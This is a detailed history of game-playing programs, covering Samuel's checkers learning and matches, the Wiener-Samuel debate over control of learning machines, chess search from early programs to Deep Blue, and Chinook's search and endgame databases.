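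For signature tables, the program kept two totals, A and D, for each combination of values. If a position had n alternatives to the book move, the program added n to A for the book move's combination and 1 to D for each alternative's combination. The score of a combination was (A − D)/(A + D). Suppose a combination arose from the book move three times, with seven alternatives each time, and from alternatives nine times. Then A is 21, D is 9, and the score is 12/30 = 0.4. Adding n to A balances the totals, so a combination that masters chose no more often than chance would score about 0.

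### How well the tables predicted master moves

Samuel trained the tables and the weighted sum on the same positions with the same 27 features. To compare them, he calculated C from the program's ratings of whole moves, as he had in 1959, except that H now included alternatives rated equal to the book move. These are some of his results:

| Book moves analyzed | C for signature tables | C for weighted sum |
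|---|---|---|
| 336 | −0.08 | −0.18 |
| 1,272 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 5,446 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 10,762 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| 50,294 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 106,477 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| 183,877 | 0.48 | 0.26 |

A C of 0.48 means that the program rated 74% of the alternatives below the master's move, and a C of 0.26 means that it rated 63% below. The weighted sum stopped improving after about 50,000 moves, while the tables kept improving until about 175,000. This is good evidence that interactions between features mattered in checkers. These values of C are not comparable with the 0.6 that Samuel's best evaluation function scored in 1959, because of the change in H. They also measure agreement with masters, which is only an indirect guide to playing strength, and they do not account for the difference in computing time between the two methods.

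Samuel also tested the trained tables on 895 representative moves. The program rated the book move above every alternative 38% of the time, and rated exactly one alternative as high or higher another 26% of the time. He added these figures to estimate that the program would choose an acceptable move about 64% of the time without looking ahead. This assumes that the one alternative in the second group was also acceptable. The program followed the book much more often with look-ahead, so search still contributed a great deal despite the better evaluation.

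### What held the method back

People still had to supply the features. Each training run took about 10 hours of machine time, so Samuel had not been able to find the best set of features, grouping or table sizes. Tables with coarse values and small groups did little better than the weighted sum. Finer values or larger groups required much more memory and many more examples, because the program had to encounter a combination repeatedly before its score was reliable.

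Some table entries remained empty even after 100,000 positions. They represented combinations of features that never arose in master games, but the program still needed them because its search examined a great many positions that masters would never have reached. Its play was erratic until it had learned a lot, unless Samuel filled the gaps with estimates from related entries. For some of these estimates, he assumed that a feature had the same effect whatever the others were, although he had introduced the tables to avoid that assumption.

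Samuel also could not run controlled tests, because his many techniques affected one another and he could not change one while holding the rest constant. He had to alter several things at once and judge from incomplete tests whether the program had improved. Games against strong players gave him another measure, but the program played few of them.

### The games against Robert Nealey

In 1961 Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman asked Samuel to include the best game his program had played in *Computers and Thought*, an early anthology on artificial intelligence that they were editing. He took the opportunity to challenge Robert Nealey, a strong player from Connecticut who was blind. The program beat Nealey in a single game in 1962.

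Accounts of Nealey's strength differ widely. IBM called him a former Connecticut champion and one of the nation's foremost players. Feigenbaum still described Nealey as the state champion, ranked fourth in the nation, in an obituary of Samuel written with the computer scientist John McCarthy (McCarthy and Feigenbaum, *Arthur Samuel*, 1990). In an account reprinted by the University of Alberta, Schaeffer found that Nealey first won the state title in 1966 and had not played in any of the premier events. According to Schaeffer and Lake's *Solving the Game of Checkers* (1996), he never rose above the class below master.

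Schaeffer later analyzed the game with Chinook, a much stronger checkers program that his team began in 1989. Chinook rated the position a draw until White's 16th move, when Nealey moved the last man guarding his back row, letting Samuel's program get a king. Chinook needed only an 11-ply search to find a forced win for Samuel's program from there. Samuel's program also blundered, on its 25th move, by weakening its back row and giving Nealey a chance to get a king and draw. In his notes, Samuel praised this move and called the win certain. Nealey missed the draw and lost two moves later.

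Nealey wrote that the machine had played "a perfect ending without one misstep", and that he had not faced such competition in the endgame from a human since 1954. He also wrote that nearly all the play before his losing move had already appeared in print. The original part of the game was therefore short, and contained a serious error by the program and two by Nealey. The win showed that the program could exploit mistakes, but it is poor evidence of master strength.

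The rematch the following year was six games played by mail over more than five months. Nealey posted his moves on cards to IBM's research center, where an IBM 7094 usually took about a minute to reply and sometimes as long as five. He won one game and drew five. Schaeffer and Lake call this a decisive victory, which seems too strong for one win in six games. The program played almost evenly with a good player who was probably not a master.

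The program used 15 features in these games. A checkers analyst picked out its six poorest moves, and Samuel replayed the positions with other numbers of features. The program did no better with 20, but with 10 it chose distinctly better moves in two of the six positions. Samuel pointed out that the version with 10 might have made worse errors in other positions.

### Hellman and Oldbury

The program did much worse against the best players in the world. In a footnote to his 1967 paper, Samuel reported that Walter Hellman, the world champion, won all four games played by mail in a 1965 match and drew one hurried game across the board. Samuel added that K. D. Hanson, the Pacific Coast champion, had recently beaten current versions of the program twice.

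According to Schaeffer's account in the University of Alberta reprint, IBM sponsored the 1966 championship match between Hellman and Oldbury on condition that both men also play Samuel's program. Each man won all four of his games against it. Schaeffer and Lake give the same score but date the games to 1965.

The year was probably 1965, since Samuel's footnote appeared only two years later and one of Schaeffer's accounts gives the same year. The draw is harder to settle. Samuel was closer to the events, and Schaeffer may have left out an informal extra game. Hellman won four games in all the accounts, and none of them records a win by the program against either man.

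Samuel quotes an anonymous reviewer who suggested that Hellman did better by mail because he had time to choose a distant objective and work towards it. The masters' complaint that the program lacked strategy fits this explanation, but one drawn game is not enough to test it.

### The 1977 match with Duke University

By the mid-1970s Samuel had stopped working on his checkers program. Eric Jensen, Tom Truscott and Bruce Wright at Duke University had written a new program, and on May 7, 1977 the two programs played two simultaneous games, with people relaying the moves by telephone. In *The Duke vs Stanford Computer-to-Computer Checker Match*, Samuel (1977) described the match as a contest between a program that used as much human knowledge of checkers as possible and his own, which had received only a list of features and examples of good play.

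The organizers ran out of time and stopped both games when the Duke program seemed to have a possible win in each. Later analysis suggested that one might still be a draw, and a bad early move by Samuel's program had marred the other. Samuel called the match less definitive than one might have liked and proposed another. He was more candid three days after the match in a letter to Jensen, now in the files of the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (1977), where he described one game as apparently lost and wrote that the Duke program "seems to be better than mine".

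Samuel's letter supports the view that the Duke program was stronger than his, but strictly speaking the match between them was unfinished. Later accounts leave out this uncertainty. In *Why can't a machine be World's Checkers Champ?* (Trissel, 1985), a Usenet discussion, Truscott wrote that his program had easily beaten Samuel's in a two-game match. McCarthy and Feigenbaum wrote that Samuel worked on checkers until his program was "outclassed in the 1970s".

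The match is weak evidence for comparing learned with hand-set evaluation, because Samuel's program was in poor condition. The signature tables in the latest version had become corrupted, so Samuel used an earlier version, which had been set to take five minutes a move. He cut this to about 22 seconds on a newer machine.

The bad early move apparently came from the program's stored book positions. When IBM staff punched the master games onto cards in about 1954, they included moves that the books had marked as losing, and the program stored some of these as recommendations. Samuel later had an expert correct the games, but the earlier version still used the old files. He noted that a few wrong examples do little harm to a learned evaluation, because the correct ones outnumber them, while a wrong stored move does harm whenever its position comes up.

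The programmers also disagreed about what made the Duke program strong. Samuel emphasized its human knowledge, but Truscott said that he and his colleagues knew only the rules of checkers and that their program had an excellent search. The Duke program won one game, drew two and lost two against Elbert Lowder, a grandmaster whom Truscott ranked about second in the world. The games were informal, and Schaeffer and Lake note that the program's win came from a lost position. W. B. Grandjean, writing in the American Checker Federation's bulletin in August 1977, thought that several thousand average players could beat either the Duke or the Stanford program.

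Samuel thought it too early to draw firm conclusions about the two approaches. He still believed that a program would need some form of machine learning before it could beat every opponent.

### How people came to think checkers was solved

Newspapers had treated the 1962 game as a computer's victory over a master. The rematch and the losses to Hellman did little to correct this, and the claims grew. In 1965 the mathematician Richard Bellman predicted that checkers would be "a completely decidable game" within ten years. *Science News* reported in 1975 that computers could already search checkers to the end of the game. In 1979 the writer Richard Restak described an improved version of Samuel's program as virtually unbeatable, even by champions.

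These claims are different, though Schaeffer lists them together. A program can be unbeatable in practice before anyone has solved the game, which means establishing the result of perfect play. The sentence Schaeffer quotes from Bellman is a forecast about computation and does not depend on the Nealey game. The forecast was too optimistic, since Schaeffer's team did not solve checkers until 2007. The claims that programs were already unbeatable were false at the time.

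The belief also spread among people who knew computers well. In the 1985 Usenet discussion, one contributor wrote that a program that moved first could always win, and another wrote that Samuel's program had been better than the world champion. Truscott and another programmer, Jim Gillogly, corrected them and noted that Samuel had never made such a claim. According to Schaeffer and Lake, Samuel apologized in private letters for the problems the misconception had caused and admitted that he had no idea how to make his program good enough to compete with the world champion.

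Schaeffer argues that the belief that Samuel had solved checkers drove researchers from checkers to chess and held back work on checkers for more than 25 years. He recalls asking a member of Canada's main science funding agency, at a conference in 1992, why it had turned down his request for money to use checkers in artificial intelligence research. The reply began, "Didn't Samuel solve that game thirty years ago?"

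The anecdote shows that the misconception had reached people with influence over research money. It is weaker evidence that the Nealey game was the main reason researchers chose chess, which had attracted them since Shannon's 1950 paper. Truscott gave another reason in 1985. He wrote that checkers was hard enough that a world-class program would take a lot of work, and few were willing to do it because people did not think of checkers as an intellectual game. The belief that checkers was solved probably added to this lack of interest.

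### The exchange between Wiener and Samuel

Before the Nealey game, Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, had used the learning program as an example in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in May 1960. Wiener (1960) rejected the common view that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. He wrote that checkers programs could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, and so escaped "from the completely effective control" of the people who made them.

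Wiener worried that people might understand a machine too late to stop it. A learning program can reach its decisions by steps its designer does not understand, and it can act faster than anyone can check. If its goal is slightly wrong, the damage may be complete before people notice. He gave the example of a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games. If the scoring rules do not match what a country really wants, the machine may win on points in a war that the country does not survive. People therefore had to be sure in advance that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

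Samuel replied in *Science* that September. In the extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he argued that a machine is not a genie and has no will. He held that its apparent intentions are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones it derives from them by the programmer's rules, and that its output contains only what people have put in, apart from the occasional malfunction.

This answers the suggestion that a machine might acquire purposes independently of its programmer, but not Wiener's main argument. A machine without a will can still do harm if people give it the wrong goal and cannot intervene in time. Samuel's own 1959 example is a harmless case of this, in which a program would learn give-away checkers while following its instructions exactly.

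In his book *God and Golem, Inc*, whose preface is dated August 1963, Wiener returned to the example and named Samuel. He accepted that the designer had, in a sense, built in everything the machine did, but denied that the designer must have foreseen it all. If Samuel had foreseen it all, Wiener argued, he would have had no difficulty beating his own program, but for a considerable period it had beaten him rather consistently. Samuel then learned to win after more instruction and practice. Wiener also thought the program might soon approach master level, and that people might already have said it had destroyed interest in checkers if the routine nature of championship play had not done so first. His book contributed to the program's exaggerated reputation.

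Samuel explained his defeats by the program differently in an interview for *Fortune*. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) reported that the program by then beat him consistently, and that he credited its memory, accuracy and speed. He said that it used no technique a person could not know, but did in seconds an analysis that would take a person years. This explains how a programmer can understand a program completely and still lose to it. It also supports part of Wiener's case, because a person who would need years to follow the analysis cannot check it during the game.

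Samuel never accepted Wiener's view. Samuel (1981), commenting in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* on an earlier paper by Wiener, wrote that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" in his later years. Samuel considered those fears largely unjustified and thought it ironic that Wiener had not lived to see how much computers had contributed to human progress.

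## Chess from the first programs to Deep Blue: the success of full-width search

Early chess programmers mostly used selective search, which Shannon had recommended, but the leading ones gave it up during the 1970s. From then until 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, the strongest chess programs examined every legal move to a certain depth and scored positions with formulas that people set largely by hand. Faster machines improved these programs fairly predictably, while automatic tuning of the formulas brought smaller and less certain gains.

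### Selective programs, 1957 to 1972

Around 1957 Alex Bernstein and three colleagues at IBM wrote what History of Information calls the first complete chess program. It ran on an IBM 704, the model Samuel was using for checkers, and could beat an inexperienced player. It looked four ply ahead and considered only seven plausible moves in each position, so it had to score at most 7⁴ = 2,401 final positions. With 35 moves in each position, it would have had to score about 1.5 million.

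Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon also wrote a selective program. They gave it a list of goals, such as keeping the material balanced and controlling the center, and it considered only moves that served one of them. Their 1958 paper, *Chess Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (reprinted as Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1988), also describes a program from Los Alamos that looked two moves ahead for each side and scored positions by material and mobility. It searched every legal move, but its programmers had to shrink the board to six squares by six and leave out the bishops. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years.

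Richard Greenblatt, an MIT programmer and a good chess player, came closer to ordinary tournament standard with Mac Hack, another selective program. According to the Computer History Museum's *Getting Going*, he gave it fifty rules of thumb based on his own knowledge of the game. It played in tournaments around Boston in 1967, and accounts put its rating between 1400 and the low 1500s. This made it a class C player, or a weak amateur, in the US federation's system, where class C starts at 1400, class A at 1800 and master level at 2200. Each class is 200 points wide, and on the Elo scale that chess federations use, a lead of 200 points predicts a score of about 76%.

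The next leading program came from Northwestern University, where engineering students Larry Atkin and Keith Gorlen began work in 1968. David Slate, a graduate student in physics, joined them in 1969. The versions up to Chess 3.6, which searched selectively, won the first three North American computer championships, from 1970 to 1972. In passages quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Chess (Program)*, Slate and Atkin nevertheless put Chess 3.6 at low class C, no better than Mac Hack. They expected its luck to run out, and its code was so disorganized that they had trouble finding the evaluation function in the listing.

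### Why Slate and Atkin gave up selection

Chess 3.6 used its evaluation function to score the positions where its search stopped. Earlier in the tree, it used the same function to rank the legal moves, then kept the best few and discarded the rest. It could therefore discard a strong move that looked bad at first, a risk Samuel had also met in checkers.

The risk of discarding the right move accumulates with depth. Suppose the ranking keeps the right move 95% of the time. To find the best line six ply deep, the program must keep the right move six times in a row, which happens only 0.95⁶, or 74%, of the time. Searching the remaining moves more deeply cannot recover a move that the program has discarded.

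Slate and Atkin had become deeply dissatisfied with their method of picking plausible moves. When they rewrote the program in 1973, a suggestion from Peter Frey, a colleague at Northwestern, led them to replace it with full-width search, "ostensibly a more primitive algorithm". The change greatly increased the computation required. With perfect move ordering, a six-ply alpha-beta search evaluates 685 final positions if it keeps seven moves per position, and about 86,000 if it keeps all 35.

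The new program, Chess 4.0, won the 1973 championship after only a few months' work and little testing. *Deep Blue System Overview* (Hsu, Campbell and Hoane, 1995) reports that its successor, Chess 4.5, had reached class A by 1976, running on a Cyber 176 supercomputer. On its usual machine, which was ten times slower, it played more than a full class worse. Faster hardware therefore accounts for much of the improvement since Chess 3.6. In 1978 a later version lost a match to David Levy, an International Master who had bet ten years earlier that no computer would beat him by then. According to *Chess and Informatics*, a set of lecture slides, the program won one game, the first a computer had won against a master.

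### How programs could afford to search deeper

Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, described all modern chess machines as "clones of Chess 4.5" in one way or another. Several of Chess 4.5's techniques were older, but their combination became the standard design.

In iterative deepening, the program searches the whole tree to one ply, then starts again and searches to two, then three, and so on until time runs out. If each ply multiplies the work by six, all the shallower searches together take only about a fifth as much work as the last one. Each search also provides a good order in which to try the moves in the next, and the program has a reasonable move ready whenever it has to stop.

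A transposition table stores search results so that a program can recognize a position it has already reached by a different order of moves. Greenblatt used one in Mac Hack. The program can reuse a stored score if the earlier search was deep enough. If it was too shallow, the best move from that search is still a good one to try first. Chess 4.5 added the killer heuristic, which tries a reply early if it has just refuted a similar move, because a reply that wins a piece after one careless move will often win it after another.

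Programs used quiescence search to meet Shannon's demand that they evaluate only quiet positions. At the end of each line, the side to move can accept the evaluation or try a capture. The opponent then has the same choice, and this continues until one side accepts the score or runs out of captures. Hsu (1999) cited an early measurement in which a program with quiescence search played as well as a program that searched four ply deeper without it. Quiescence search usually multiplied the number of positions searched by two to four, while four more ply could multiply it by up to a thousand.

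Chess 4.5 also saved time on evaluation. If one side had lost so much material that no other feature could make up for it, the program skipped the rest of the formula. This helps a full-width program a great deal, because it has to follow so many bad moves. Hsu estimated that in a 12-ply search, one side is ahead by more than a pawn in 60 to 90% of positions.

The remaining way to search deeper was to build a faster machine. Ken Thompson and Joe Condon of Bell Laboratories built Belle, a computer with special circuits for generating moves and evaluating positions. By 1980 it was examining 160,000 positions a second, according to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*. In 1982 the $17,000 machine beat Cray Blitz, a program running on a $10 million supercomputer. Belle searched about 8 ply in the middle game and was the first computer to earn a US master's rating.

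Belle had also beaten Chaos, one of the few remaining selective programs, in a playoff for the 1980 world computer championship. Tony Marsland's survey *Computer Chess and Search* calls this perhaps the best evidence until then that deeper search more than makes up for an apparent lack of knowledge. But the evidence is weak, because the two programs differed in many ways besides depth. Thompson measured the effect of depth better by having Belle play itself.

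### The Belle experiments and diminishing returns

Thompson tested versions of Belle that were identical except for their search depth. In the first experiment, each version from 3 to 7 ply played 20 games against the version that searched one ply deeper. The 3-ply version scored 4 points out of 20 against the 4-ply version, and the 4-ply version scored 5½ against the 5-ply version. The average gain was 246 rating points per ply. In the second experiment, published in 1983, every version from 4 to 9 ply played 20 games against every other, 300 games in all. The average gain was 217 points per ply.

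A gain of about 200 points a ply is a whole rating class, and a programmer could get it without knowing anything more about chess. Each extra ply required a machine roughly six times as fast. Hsu and his co-authors reported that games between different machines, and between machines and people, later confirmed the basic rate of improvement. That confirmation matters because a program playing a shallower copy of itself faces an opponent whose evaluation has all the same faults.

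Thompson's results also suggested that the gains were tapering off at greater depths, but 20 games are too few to measure this. If the deeper version scores 15 out of 20, the usual 95% confidence interval for its true expected score runs from 56% to 94%, which corresponds to a rating gain of about 40 to 480 points. The experiments as a whole clearly show that deeper search helped, but they cannot show whether the ninth ply added less strength than the sixth.

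In *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, Heinz (2000) argued that all the earlier experiments of this kind had played too few games. Other researchers had measured gains of 195 to 232 points per ply with four more programs, but none had played more than 80 games per match at fixed depths. Heinz estimated that at least 1,000 were necessary. He ran seven matches, with a total of 14,650 games, using Fritz 6, a strong commercial program. The percentages below are for the version that searched one ply deeper.

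| Depths compared (ply) | Games | Won | Drawn | Lost | Rating gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 5 | 3,000 | 56% | 31% | 13% | 159 |
| 7 and 6 | 3,000 | 55% | 36% | 10% | 169 |
| 8 and 7 | 3,000 | 49% | 40% | 11% | 137 |
| 9 and 8 | 2,500 | 44% | 45% | 11% | 118 |
| 10 and 9 | 1,050 | 41% | 48% | 10% | 112 |
| 11 and 10 | 1,050 | 38% | 51% | 10% | 101 |
| 12 and 11 | 1,050 | 36% | 52% | 12% | 84 |

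The gain from each extra ply fell by half between 7 and 12 ply, though the twelfth ply still added 84 points. With 95% confidence, the ninth and later ply each added less than the sixth or the seventh. As depth increased, the deeper version won less often and drew more, but it did not lose more often. Heinz tested only one program, Fritz, and his depths are not strictly comparable with Belle's because Fritz extended some lines and cut others short.

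### What search finds that a formula misses

Suppose a knight can move to a square where it attacks the enemy king and queen at once. The king has to move, and the knight then takes the queen. Before the knight moves, the material may be level, and an ordinary evaluation does not show that one side is about to lose its queen. A search limited to captures will not find the threat either, because the knight's first move captures nothing. A full-width search of three ply finds it with no more knowledge than the value of a queen.

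A programmer could add a feature for such double attacks to the formula, but it would need exceptions, for instance when a pawn can take the knight or when the king can escape by giving check. The formula would also need features for pins, trapped pieces, overloaded defenders and many other tactical patterns, all of which interact. The search handles all these cases by playing out the moves, and it also finds the refutation if the attack does not work.

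In chess, searching one ply deeper improved a program more reliably than refining its evaluation formula. An extra ply corrects many kinds of errors in almost any position, including errors the programmer never thought of. A new evaluation feature helps only in the positions where it applies, and it can make play worse if its weight is wrong or it takes too long to compute. Hsu and his co-authors wrote that by the late 1970s, faster hardware combined with full-width search had clearly become the single most effective way to improve a chess program.

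Search could not make up for every gap in the evaluation. An endgame is much more likely to be drawn when each side has one bishop and the two move on squares of opposite colors, even if one side is a pawn or two ahead. The draw may be dozens of moves away, far beyond the reach of any search. The chips in Deep Thought 2, a prototype for Deep Blue that played from 1991 to 1995, could not detect this situation, so its designers added a correction in software. The correction slowed the machine and caused errors at the interface between hardware and software, but the designers judged the missing knowledge important enough to keep the correction.

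People could also exploit such gaps. In 1984 Levy played four games against Cray Blitz, a program about as strong as he was, and won all four by steering toward positions that computers handled badly.

### How Deep Thought learned from master games

Hsu and other graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University built Deep Thought in the late 1980s. It searched about 700,000 positions a second, and they tuned part of its evaluation automatically. It was the first machine in this line to play at grandmaster strength, and in 1988 it became the first computer to beat a grandmaster in tournament play.

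Murray Campbell wrote its evaluation function, which had roughly 100 adjustable parameters, and guessed their initial values. Andreas Nowatzyk then wrote a program to improve them using 868 grandmaster games. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Automated Tuning* places the method in a line of work that goes back to Samuel's book learning. Like Samuel, the team used only the winner's moves and tried to make the evaluation prefer them to the alternatives. It worked as follows:

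1. For each position, Deep Thought searched three ply, plus captures, after every legal move. It recorded the features of the position at the end of the best line, so that the score was still a weighted sum and the program could recalculate it for any new weights.
2. The tuning program took the current scores and raised the target for the grandmaster's move slightly, while lowering the targets for the others. With 19 alternatives, it might add 19 points to the grandmaster's move and take 1 point from each of the rest, so that scores did not rise overall.
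3. It calculated the weights that came closest to these targets, by minimizing the sum of the squared errors.
4. It repeated the process with the new weights.

The team ignored a move if the search changed the score by more than half a pawn, assuming that the change came from tactics, which no change in the weights could account for. Later versions adjusted the weights according to how badly the program had misjudged the grandmaster's move.

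The first tuned version of the program agreed with grandmasters more often but played no better. Later versions played somewhat better, though mostly as measured in games against other versions of the program. The best weights usually appeared after 10 to 15 rounds of tuning, although agreement with the grandmasters kept rising until round 20 or 30. The tuning also tended to push the scores of good and bad moves closer together, which made play erratic, so the team had to add a correction to keep them apart. Some features came up too rarely in 868 games for the program to learn their weights reliably.

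Another difficulty was that Deep Thought searched nine ply or more in games, but the team had time to search only three ply when tuning the weights. Weights that best predict a grandmaster's move after a three-ply search may partly correct for tactics that the search misses, a correction that is unnecessary in a nine-ply search. The team found that deeper searches gave better tuning results, so limited search speed held back the tuning as well as the play.

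The tuning still improved the relative values of the pieces at different stages of the game. When the team let it adjust whole tables, the adjusted values reflected some known principles that Campbell had not put in, for instance that advancing a pawn is worth more near the center. The team never fully exploited this, because the table tuning became reliable only near the end of the Deep Thought project. Anantharaman, another member of the team, returned to the problem in 1997 with a software version of Deep Thought and new methods for maximizing its agreement with masters.

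### Deep Blue's search

In October 1989 Deep Thought lost to Garry Kasparov, the world champion. Hsu and Campbell had just moved to IBM, and in 1995 they and Joseph Hoane used the depth experiments to estimate how fast a machine would have to be to beat him. Kasparov was about 350 rating points stronger, and they added another 200 because he could study the machine's games. At about 200 points a ply, making up 550 points required searching roughly three ply deeper. Each extra ply multiplied the work by about six, so the machine had to be 6³ = 216 times as fast, which meant searching about 150 million positions a second.

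In *Deep Blue*, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) describe the machine they built. The 1997 version had 30 processors and 480 special chess chips, each of which could search 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. The usual figure of 200 million positions a second for the whole machine applies to quiet positions. The machine searched about 100 million a second in sharp positions and averaged 126 million in its longer searches against Kasparov.

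In a typical 12-ply search, one processor searched the first four ply and shared out the resulting positions among the processors, which searched four more ply in software. The chips searched the last four, together with the captures and other forcing moves that followed. In three minutes, Deep Blue completed a full-width search of 12.2 ply on average. With perfect ordering and 35 moves per position, a 12-ply search has about 3.7 billion final positions. At its average speed, Deep Blue could examine about 23 billion positions in three minutes, which means that much of its effort went into quiescence search, duplicated work and extending selected lines.

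The extensions followed up pairs of moves in which one side makes a threat and the other has few good replies. The program credited the line with only a fraction of a ply for each pair, because searching two ply deeper every time would have produced a search that never finished. It kept separate credits for White and Black. Once a side's credit passed 2, the program searched the line deeper and deducted the extra ply from the credit. For example, a credit of 2.5 extended the search by one ply. A single forcing move therefore had little effect, but a series of them could take the search to about 40 ply.

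Extending selected lines reduced the depth of Deep Blue's full-width search by about two ply. Its designers thought this worthwhile because strong players calculate forcing lines far deeper than any uniform search can reach. They still wanted the full-width search as "insurance" against simple errors. Deep Blue therefore used selection to choose which lines to extend, unlike the selective programs of the 1960s, which used it to choose which moves to ignore.

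### What people set and what programs tuned

Deep Blue's evaluation was far more elaborate than those of earlier fast machines. Its chips could recognize about 8,000 features, each with its own value, and the score was essentially their sum. Many features combined several conditions. The table for rooks had 192 entries for each side, and the entry used depended on whether an enemy pawn stood on the rook's file, which of four kinds of obstacle it faced, whether one of the rook's own pawns was on the file, how central the file was, and whether zero, one or two rooks were in front of their own pawns (2 × 4 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 192). This resembles Samuel's signature tables, but people supplied most of Deep Blue's values.

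Building the evaluation into the chips also removed the usual trade-off between knowledge and speed. On an ordinary computer, the work a chip did for one position would have taken up to 40,000 instructions. On the chip, a full evaluation took the same time however many of its features the programmers used. But they could not add features once IBM had made the chips. They could only change the weights, which were hard to choose for 8,000 features.

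According to Campbell and colleagues, people created and tuned the large majority of the features and weights by hand. Automatic tools helped in two places:

- One tool repeatedly adjusted the weights of selected features to see whether they settled on stable values. If they did not, the team suspected that the feature needed more context and examined it by hand. This led them to redesign several features, including mobility, king safety and rooks on files, for the 1997 chips. The tool identified the problems, and people worked out the solutions.
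- The other tool tuned weights for the pawns that shelter the king. It used comparison training, which Tesauro, in *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training*, had introduced for backgammon. The learner receives two alternatives and learns to agree with an expert about which is better. The results showed that the hand-set weights were systematically too low, and the team raised them before the 1997 match.

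The two pawn-shelter tables held 768 of the evaluation's 8,096 table entries. The designers reported some evidence that the change improved play, which suggests that automatic tuning could correct experts even in a well-studied part of the game. They also wrote that their tuning, both manual and automatic, was far from complete. It did not use learning from play, an approach that continued in much slower programs such as *KnightCap*.

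Deep Blue also used past games in the opening. Grandmasters prepared a book of about 4,000 positions by hand. Outside the book, the machine gave a bonus of up to half a pawn to moves that had been popular or successful in a database of 700,000 games. The team wrote the formula for the bonus themselves.

### The matches of 1996 and 1997

The first Deep Blue had 216 chips and searched 50 to 100 million positions a second. It played Kasparov in February 1996 and was level with him after four games, but he won the last two games and the match, 4–2. Hsu thought that Kasparov had identified the machine's weaknesses by then, and concluded that speed alone was apparently not enough.

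For the rematch, the team more than doubled the number of chips, but they considered the search good enough and spent most of their time on the evaluation. They increased the number of features from about 6,400 to over 8,000, partly in response to mistakes in the 1996 games and in practice games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. They also made the weights easy to change, and changed some between games of the match. Deep Blue won 3½–2½ in May 1997.

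The speed was close to the 150 million positions a second that Hsu and his co-authors had estimated two years earlier. The match does not confirm their estimate, because the evaluation had also changed and a one-point margin over six games could easily have gone the other way. Campbell and colleagues considered the large search, the extensions and the complex evaluation all critical, and thought the machine might have searched significantly better if they had let it prune some moves.

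## Chinook: checkers won by search, databases and hand-set evaluation

Chinook won the world man-machine checkers title in 1994, three years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta had begun work on it in 1989. Like Deep Blue, it relied on deep search and a hand-set evaluation function. It also had endgame databases, which give the exact result of every position with few pieces left. Such databases matter much more in checkers than in chess. The team later extended them and used them to prove that checkers is a draw with correct play.

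### How the parts worked together

Chinook played its first moves from an opening book, then searched. If a line of play reached a position in the databases, the program used the exact result. Otherwise it stopped at some depth and used its evaluation function. Schaeffer, Culberson and colleagues (1991), in *Reviving the Game of Checkers*, called knowledge the program's Achilles' heel, but thought that the databases made up for much of this weakness.

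Chinook's search used alpha-beta pruning, iterative deepening and a transposition table, as chess programs did. At the tournament rate of thirty moves an hour, its minimum depth averaged 19 ply, and it often followed important lines to 30 ply or more. Deep Blue ran on a far more powerful machine, but its full-width search averaged 12.2 ply because chess has many more legal moves per position.

The evaluation function added up 25 weighted features, with separate weights for four phases of the game. Schaeffer and Lake wrote that they settled the features and weights only after long discussions with a checkers expert. The expert was Norman Treloar, who designed most of the program's checkers knowledge. On Chinook's scale a checker was worth 100 points, and an advantage of 75 usually meant the game was over.

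Some positions looked quiet but were not, most often because of the two-for-one, in which a player gives up one piece and then captures two. It caused about half of the evaluation's gross errors. Written rules for spotting it involved 28 of the 32 squares, and the programmers kept finding exceptions. A special search at every position would have been too slow. After 1992 the team instead listed 8 million patterns, searched each one in advance and stored one bit for whether the combination worked, in a table of one megabyte. Together with a few simpler patterns, the table removed about three-quarters of the major errors.

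### Computing the endings backwards

The databases also moved work from the game to the preparation, on a much larger scale. The method, retrograde analysis, starts from positions whose result follows directly from the rules. A player who has no pieces or no legal move has lost. The computer then goes through the other positions repeatedly, applying two rules:

- A position is a win for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
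- It is a loss if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.

When another pass finds no new wins or losses, the remaining positions are draws, because neither player can force a win.

The team did this for one piece, then two, then three, and so on. A lone piece gives 120 positions, since a king of either color can stand on 32 squares and a man on only 28 (it becomes a king on the last row). Every capture leads to a position with fewer pieces, whose result the computer already has. The work grows quickly, as these totals show:

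| Largest number of pieces | Positions in total | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 million | 1989 |
| 6 | 2.7 billion | 1990 |
| 7 | 37 billion | 1992 |
| 8 | 444 billion | By 1996 |
| 10 | 39 trillion | 2005 |

Chinook's databases covered every position with up to a given number of pieces, and each entry, if computed correctly, gave the position's exact value. Samuel's rote learning had stored only estimates, for a small selection of positions.

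To save space, the team stored only whether each position was won, lost or drawn. The 10-piece databases fit into 237 gigabytes, or about 154 positions per byte. As a result, Chinook could reach a won position and still not find the win. Schaeffer reported in *Checkers*, an article from about 1991, that this happened in some six-piece endings even with 25-ply searches. One 10-piece position takes 279 ply to win.

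### Why exact endings help so much in checkers

Captures are compulsory in checkers, so a long line of play often removes many pieces. By about 1991, a three-minute search from the starting position reached the databases. At the 1990 US championship, Chinook announced a draw by the tenth move in eight of its 32 games. Schaeffer and Lake later described a 22-piece position that the program had proved to be a win.

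Exact results created a new problem because minimax treats all draws as equal. In one game against Marion Tinsley, the world champion, Chinook passed up a chance to win a checker because it had found that every line led to a draw. A person would have taken the checker and made the opponent find the right defense. The team therefore gave draws different scores, from a third of a checker down to slightly below zero, so that Chinook would choose the ones hardest for the opponent. In April 1994 it won three games against Derek Oldbury after announcing each as a draw.

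The opening book covered the part of the game farthest from the databases. By 1996 it held 60,000 positions, mostly from published analysis. The team had checked each one by computer and made hundreds of corrections. They also looked for sound moves that nobody had published, since Tinsley had a phenomenal memory and was unlikely to lose to a line he had studied.

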